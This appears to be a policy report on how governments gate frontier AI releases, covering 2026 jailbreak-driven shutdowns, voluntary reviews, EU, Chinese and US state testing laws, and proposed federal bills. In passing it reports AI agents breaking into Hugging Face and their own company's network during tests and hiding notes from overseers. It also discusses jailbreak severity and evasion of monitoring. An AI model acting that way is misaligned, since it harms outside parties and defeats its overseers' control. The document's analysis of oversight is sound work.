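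Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

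The dispute was partly about how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that probably no model could be made fully resistant, and it considered narrow jailbreaks acceptable. The government had published no standard of its own, but it treated one narrow jailbreak as sufficient reason to act. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt essentially all releases by the leading developers. That is probably true, since UK AISI's experts had found even universal jailbreaks in every system they tested up to the end of 2025.

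Anthropic has since proposed a way to score the severity of a jailbreak, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would use four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A regulator could use such a scale to decide in advance which findings justify a delay, but the scale would apply to the same companies that are drafting it.

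### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 customers

On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that US officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners and would approve access "customer by customer." The request came out of talks with the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

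OpenAI opened the preview on June 26 to roughly 20 customers. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth," in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The secretaries of commerce and the treasury took part. OpenAI extended the preview worldwide on July 7, according to 9to5Mac, and released the model to everyone on July 9.

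CAISI's evaluation mattered by SecureWorld's measure, because officials made the wider release depend on it. It is less clear whether the evaluation made the model safer. Quartz does not identify the concerns, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed a serious weakness or a trivial one.

OpenAI agreed to a request that no published order compelled it to accept. But the government had just shut down its main rival's best model, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Quartz points out that a customer list drawn up with the government went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. The agencies had not yet finished designing that review.

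| Model | Who held it back | Restriction began | General release | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 7 | none (Fable 5, of the same class, on June 9) | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | June 12 | none planned (some US organizations on June 26) | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |

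The 19 days are a fairly clean measure, because Fable 5 was already on sale and would have stayed on sale. The 13 days are less certain. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limited preview to the government's request, but also gives the jump in the model's abilities as a reason for releasing it in phases, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. The model might also have been ready before June 26, in which case the delay was longer.

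### The framework, the accord and the December deadlines

The order's 60-day period ended on August 1. Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that officials had settled the framework's outline and would show companies a draft. The White House had not published details of how developers would submit models, how agencies would test them, or what would happen based on the results.

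The framework was still secret in September. On September 9, the advocacy group ARI sent Trump its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged the White House to publish the framework and develop it openly. Unless the procedure is public, outsiders can't check whether officials treat developers alike, and small developers can't know what to prepare for. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them, but those reasons don't apply to the procedure.

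On September 29, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Microsoft, which had an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

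The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
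| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep every promise on the list and still release a new model in January before its auditor had looked at anything. The accord may improve how companies manage risk, but it does not make release conditional on an audit.

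The June 12 directive was the only measure in this series that clearly had the force of law. The department issued it under export control powers, which restrict technology based on who receives it. An order based on nationality is poorly suited to addressing a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use the jailbreak just as well.

### What the delays achieved

The case for holding a model back is strongest when someone makes use of the delay. Project Glasswing did this well by giving partners the model while attackers lacked it, so the partners could find and repair flaws in their own software. During the GPT-5.6 preview, about 20 customers could at least try the model, and OpenAI planned to use their experience to reduce needless blocking.

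The Fable 5 shutdown gave defenders nothing they could use. Its measurable result was a classifier that stopped one technique, and Anthropic could probably have trained it with the model online, as developers do for most jailbreaks. But if the technique had been as dangerous as officials feared, 19 more days of open access would have been a serious risk. The evidence that the technique was harmless became public only after the shutdown had begun, and officials who wait for such evidence will sometimes act too late.

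The June reviews also missed a worse problem, the reckless behavior that Anthropic later found in Mythos 5. The argument in June was about whether users could misuse the model, and nobody seems to have asked what it might do on its own.

In the same week that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A review of the release could not have prevented this, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests. The 30-day period in the June order also doesn't cover earlier internal use. It starts when a developer offers the government access to a model, and by then staff may have been using the model for months.

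### What the delays cost

Opponents of a release gate often cite its cost, but few cost figures are available from the 2026 cases. OpenAI and Anthropic do not say how much the delays cost in their posts explaining them.

OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. The loss of access was clearest with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released for defensive work. The directive cut off every Glasswing partner for at least 14 days. Foreign partners waited longer, and on July 9 the model was still limited to a narrow set of American organizations.

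The loss was limited because the directive didn't apply to Anthropic's other models. Partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of flaws. Measuring the loss would require knowing how many more flaws Mythos 5 would have found in those weeks, and how many of those an attacker would have found first. Anthropic's account of the shutdown includes neither figure.

Organizations outside these programs had fewer resources to rely on. Under the June order, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But such organizations are unlikely to be among the first 20 customers on a government list.

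The restriction on GPT-5.6 affected ordinary customers because it covered the whole family of models, including Terra, a cheaper version that OpenAI describes as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Customers who would have switched to Terra on June 26 paid roughly double for 13 more days. Fable 5's users had to return to older models with a few minutes' notice. Since Fable 5 came back, its new classifier has also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

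A letter that takes effect at once, with no explanation of the problem, creates uncertainty that nobody can plan for. Developers can plan for a 30-day review, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider including one in their release schedules. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns developers and their customers that they may now need ways to establish the nationality of everyone who uses a model. Businesses may also hesitate to build on a new model if it could be withdrawn without warning. This uncertainty probably does more harm than the 19 days themselves, but its harm is also the hardest to measure. A clear law could remove much of it.

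OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A thousand such chips would take 29 days to do 700,000 hours of computing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.4 million, which most university groups could not afford, though it is a small sum for a leading developer. OpenAI says the testing is more intensive than for any earlier release. The testing has continued since the model was released, so only part of the cost was incurred before release.

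Skilled people may be scarcer than chips. Anthropic doubled its safeguards team by moving people from other work, and it has promised to assign technical staff to government evaluators during future tests. It doesn't give the team's size, so the salary cost is unknown.

American developers often argue that any delay helps competitors who don't wait. The table shows how much of a developer's lead over open-weight rivals various delays would use up. The two longer leads are the low and high ends of the range UK AISI gave in 2025 for hacking. The gap had shrunk by early 2026, so the table also includes an assumed lead of three months to show what happens if the gap keeps narrowing.

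| Delay | Share of a 10-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| 19 days (Fable 5) | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| 30 days (June order) | 10% | 16% | 33% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 30% | 49% | 99% |

These shares are upper limits. While officials test a model, the developer's staff can use it to build the next one, so the developer's lead in research may hardly change even if its lead in released products shrinks. The losses also don't add up from one release to the next. If every model comes out 30 days late, the developer is always 30 days behind where it would have been. The loss would grow only if each review also delayed the start of work on the next model.

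For security, the lead matters mainly because it gives defenders time to use a strong model while attackers must get past its safeguards, before someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capabilities and no effective safeguards. A delay wastes much less of this time if defenders get the model early than if they have to wait too. In this respect, the GPT-5.6 preview was better designed than the June order, under which the government's 30 days come before trusted partners get access.

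### Discretion in place of a rule

The administration argues that the government can protect the country without a licensing system. In the order's preamble, the administration accepts that advanced models raise new national security concerns and promises to address them with industry, without "overly burdensome regulation." The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. SiliconANGLE attributes the Fable 5 directive to fear that foreign adversaries would use the model against American companies and infrastructure.

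Sacks, who now co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blames Anthropic for the alarm. He says its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks conceded that there was "some truth to it." Acting case by case also lets officials move within hours, without being tied to an outdated test.

Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI agreed to the limited preview but said this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default. Altman still saw some value in the scrutiny, telling CNBC that a company that wants to release powerful models widely needs to be confident in its safety claims, or the world will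 become uncomfortable very fast.

Anthropic believes a statute should let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It considered the June 12 directive a violation of those principles. Each of the bills now before Congress would write some form of review into law.

Personal and financial interests make the lack of a process more troubling. In March, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the label "Orwellian." Three months after that dispute began, the same administration shut down Anthropic's best models over a flaw that rivals' products shared. On the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government held shares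 in a developer, it would profit from approving that developer's models quickly.

None of this shows that the government favored OpenAI or punished Anthropic. The Commerce Department might have reacted to Amazon's report the same way no matter who had made the model. But it gave Anthropic no detailed reasons at the time, and the framework that might have explained its standards was still unpublished three months later.

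## Laws that already require testing

Developers already work under binding rules in the European Union, China and California, and New York and Illinois will add theirs on January 1, 2027. These laws create three different kinds of duty:

- A duty to test obliges a developer to try to make its model do harm and to record what happens.
- A duty to publish a plan obliges it to describe how it will handle the risks, and then to do what it described.
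- A duty to obtain approval keeps the model from the public until an official agrees.

A law that requires approval always prevents developers from releasing a system until a condition is met. A law that requires testing does this only if the testing must come before release, and a published plan does it only if the developer includes such a condition in the plan.

### Europe's duty to test

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing," another term for red teaming. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents to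 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's list, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, also includes a duty to notify the Commission of such models. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

Article 55 sets no deadline for the tests. The Act's preamble calls for evaluation "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, and allows either the developer or independent outsiders to do it. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, so a developer that tested only after release would have a weak legal position without clearly missing a deadline.

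Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs it must give the AI Office a safety framework, decide that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and report on each new model. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55 and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential, so it may know much more about a model than the public does.

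For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers it gained on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it itself, order corrective measures, order a developer to take a model off the market, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and says that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

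Developers still don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so it goes on sale unless officials act. To act in time, the Commission needs people who can test a leading model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. UK AISI, which does little besides such testing, needed five months and outside help to build one of its test networks.

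### China's approval before launch

China has the closest thing to a working system of government approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which describes almost any popular chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the service and can withhold the filing, so in practice it works much like a license. The agency had listed 302 services by the end of 2024, which at least shows that a government can run such a system for hundreds of products.

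The test required before release mostly concerns content. Under a technical document from February 2024, providers are to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, draw at least 1,000 of them, and have people judge the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The risks include subversion, promotion of terrorism, discrimination, and violations of privacy and business ethics. None of the 31 covers a model's ability to break into a network or help a novice grow a virus.

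A 90% pass mark is also poorly suited to finding rare, severe harm, since a service can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. It better suits what seems to have been the Chinese regulators' aim of keeping forbidden speech to a tolerable level. Supporters of mandatory red teaming can therefore cite China as proof that approval before launch is administratively possible, but not as evidence that it catches dangerous capabilities. The measures also exempt research and internal use, and it is less clear how they apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

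### Two American attempts

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 came closest to a national testing rule in the United States. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their plans, security measures and red-team test results to the government. The order did not require models to pass the tests or let officials block a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring regular reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Since then, federal testing before release has depended on the voluntary reviews and sudden directives of 2026.

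California's SB 1047 was far stronger. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have required developers to write safety protocols and build in a means of shutdown before they began training. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to third-party audits. The bill would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a new state agency.

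California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face strict rules while a smaller one making critical decisions would not. Newsom wanted rules that were based on evidence of how the systems behave and could adapt as the technology changed.

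Part of the veto's argument has held up well. Any rule based on computing power can miss specialized biology models, and the worry about false reassurance is serious. But skill at cyberattacks has mostly grown with general ability, so the largest models have been the right ones to watch. The objection to size didn't last long. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses computing power to define what it covers but drops the vetoed bill's ban on unreasonable risk and its audits.

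### California, New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 took key elements from a report by a state expert group. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it almost word for word. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer," which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

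California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains SB 53's core duties. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, and reviews all this when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally." By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

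None of this requires a developer to red team. A company must describe how it "approaches" outside assessment, but it could presumably say that it doesn't use any. The law doesn't specify a test or a passing result. It does require a company to comply with its own framework, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a framework promises expert red teaming before every release, skipping it violates the law. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue.

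The law leaves some gaps. A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. On a plain reading, it could drop a promised test, release the model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. A smaller developer that trains an equally powerful model is also exempt from the main duties. Its transparency report needs only basic facts, such as the model's languages, release date and intended uses, and does not have to describe the risks.

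New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the amended text became final on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The June version would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also has lower fines than the original proposal and does not require the third-party audits that earlier drafts did.

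Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not tests. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while the European wording is "without undue delay."

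New York defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if more than 50 people are killed or injured or damage exceeds $1 billion. None of the 2026 break-ins came near those thresholds. They might have been covered only by the category for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents might qualify because they hid notes for one another and attacked their own company's network. A model that attacked the wrong website after mistaking it for the exercise's target probably would not.

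Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make payment depend on the result.

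The audit covers paperwork and procedure more than models. The auditor reports on whether the company complied with the law, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor does not have to attack a model, and the audit is not tied to a release. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and sends the redacted version to the state. Still, an auditor who can read the unredacted test records may well notice when a company has skipped a test or described one too favorably. Under California's SB 53, nobody outside the developers is in a position to do this.

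The Illinois act requires developers to publish a framework starting in 2028, but it sets no later start date for the transparency report, which must summarize assessments made under that framework. The report therefore appears to be required from January 2027, when the act takes effect. This mismatch won't affect developers that already have a framework for California.

| Law | Main duty | Who does the testing | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
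|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model and reduce its risks | The developer, often with outsiders | The AI Office, in confidence | The European Commission, if it intervenes |
| China's Interim Measures | Obtain a filing before public launch | The provider, followed by official review | The Cyberspace Administration | The Cyberspace Administration |
| California SB 53 | Publish a plan and follow it | Whoever the plan names | The public, in summary | No official |
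| New York RAISE Act | Publish a plan, follow it and register | Whoever the plan names | The public, in summary | No official, on safety grounds |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Whoever the plan names | The public, in summary; the auditor, in full | No official, on safety grounds |

James Zhang describes the general pattern: on biological and cyber misuse, governments have mostly enforced transparency and left the technical measures to developers.

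### One model, followed to its release date

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it on March 1, 2027. The developer has signed the European Code and will host the model itself. Its red team can't rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so the model is a near-threshold system.

The developer's calendar would look roughly like this:

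- **November 2026.** The training run passes 10²⁵ operations, and the company notifies the European Commission.
- **December.** Staff start using the model. The company's next quarterly summary to California covers any assessment it has made of the risks from that use.
- **By January 1.** The company registers in New York and Illinois, giving its addresses, owners and contacts.
- **January and February.** It red teams the model to satisfy Article 55 and its own framework, and writes up the results.
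- **March 1.** It publishes one transparency report for all three states, sends its model report to the AI Office, and opens the model to customers that morning.

No official in Europe or America had to approve any of this. In the three states, the inconclusive biology result becomes a few lines in a public summary, perhaps with some details removed for security. The company's response depends on its own framework. If the framework requires stronger safeguards when results are uncertain, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4, the company must apply them. If it requires them only for a proven danger, the company may release the model as it is. Europe is stricter, because Article 55 requires mitigation as well as testing. But if the AI Office receives the full report only on release day, it can't review it beforehand, and any order to restrict the model would come after people had begun using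 it.

China would block the launch on March 1 if the filing was incomplete. But the Chinese assessment might not cover the biology result, and the model could fail because of its answers about politics. Leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in China, so the company would also need a local partner or a change of policy.

If the company is behind schedule and skips a red-team exercise it promised in its framework, a first fine of $1 million in California would equal about four and a half hours of its revenue. The European maximum of 3% would be $60 million, or 11 days' revenue. If a rival has just launched, only the European fine looks large enough to be a reason to wait, and officials would have to justify the maximum after an investigation. A state can also sue over a false statement, and the publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

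If the company published the weights instead, the timetable in Europe and the three states would be the same. The Commission could order the model off the market, but anyone who had downloaded it would still have a copy. The first Illinois audit could not start until at least ten months after the release.

In New York and Illinois, an early-access program counts as deployment if outsiders are given the model to use, but not if they are given it mainly to evaluate. If a developer gave its model to 50 companies in January to secure their own software, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the transparency report would probably be due then.

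### How much the published frameworks promise

The American state laws are only as strict as the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, and the European Code relies on such frameworks too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

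Low marks were likely because the comparison was with industries that have managed accidents for decades. A fairer standard is what other AI companies already do. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Best practice among the 12 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
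| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Several of the weaknesses matter for a legal duty. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks they hadn't already thought of, which is much of the purpose of open-ended red teaming. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a stated way to measure it, and many companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, which an attorney general would have trouble proving they had violated. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would violate a framework under SB 53.

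Some companies measured their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a commitment. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Some commitments had weakened between versions, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

The study scored only what companies wrote, and a company with a thin document may still test thoroughly. The scoring also required judgment, and frameworks have changed since the study came out, just before SB 53 took effect. Under the new law, publication lets outsiders compare frameworks and shame companies with weak ones, but fines for breaking a promise give companies a reason to promise less. A legal minimum, such as a required list of tests, would remove that incentive, but none of the three states has one.

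### Enforcement so far

The AI Office began cautiously, and the accounts cited here describe questions and an investigation but no fine. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a member, had complained that the EU learned about the break-in from a company blog post. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms. In November, the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

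Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased model in a hacking test seems to fit that description. But *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a Commission document, explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A coding agent that the whole company uses might therefore count as on the market, even if an experimental one in a sandbox doesn't. The outcome of this dispute will decide whether Europe's duty to test starts when a developer first puts a model to work or only when customers get it.

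New York is still hiring staff to oversee the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the office in charge of the act had just hired its first full-time employee. The governor also said then that the state could require safeguards like an AI "kill switch." The act lets the office write rules to carry out its provisions, but the additions it mentions all concern reporting and publication, so a kill switch would probably need a new law. On November 17 the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers have until January 1 to register.

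## Proposals for mandatory release gates

Congress has not made testing a condition of release, but by early December 2026 its members had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who does the testing and whether developers need approval before release, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

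### Where the proposals came from

A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to a red-teaming mandate. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would bar developers from deploying a covered model, even as open source, unless they complied with a testing program at the Department of Energy. The program's red teams would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks attackers were likely to use. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

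FRONTIER began in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Under the draft, licensed private companies called independent verification organizations would assess the most powerful models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this override made it harmful on balance.

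The version introduced in July gave the Commerce Secretary the power to block models. Trahan announced a revised version on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal partner. Hashim and colleagues report that neither this revision nor the other two bills would override stronger state laws.

MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It was written by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE as a minimum standard that states may build on.

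Another bill would have given an AI Safety Board access to models 45 days before release, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Some members of Congress prefer to regulate what happens after release. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

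Developers have also made proposals. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint under which CAISI would review the most capable models before release. The same month, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, in a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The draft bill Anthropic later showed lawmakers was narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

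Anthropic said the draft represented its June proposals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replied that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training.

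### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who tests | What a release requires | Who can stop a model | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI | A review, unless CAISI misses its deadline | Nobody, under the review | Periodic outside assessments |
| FRONTIER (July text) | Private verifiers | A published report | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Emergency orders can stop it |
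| Third Way's plan (August) | CAISI or private verifiers | A finding that the model is safe to release | Whoever Congress puts in charge | Continuous oversight, but the gate is at public release |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Private evaluators | No approval; evaluations are periodic | The government, for an imminent risk | Orders can cover use as well as release |
| MONITOR (December) | Private verifiers | Approval | The government | Approval applies to release |
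| SAFE (December draft) | Government evaluators | Testing, and meeting government standards | Commerce Secretary | Testing comes before internal use too |

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the center-left think tank Third Way, argues that someone should have to decide whether each new frontier model is safe to release, and that a model that fails should stay off the market. Sexton says the aim is not to give the government a standing veto, but any rule that can keep a model off the market gives someone a veto over that model. The plan tries to limit this power by requiring decisions to be time-bound and, where possible, reversible. It would also give people who defend critical infrastructure access first, as Project Glasswing did.

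The July version of FRONTIER was not a release gate because, as Sexton points out, it never required anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for another 90 on a full one, renewable only with a new finding. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

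The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk more broadly than the word "imminent" suggests. The risk must be "present or impending," and it counts as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be close. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

The proposals would have had very different effects on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattack before releasing it on November 17. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have reviewed the model and recommended any changes, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release it. The July FRONTIER text would have let OpenAI release the model on November 17 unless the Secretary had issued an emergency order. MONITOR would have required OpenAI to get approval before release. SAFE would have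 had government evaluators test the model before OpenAI's staff began using it.

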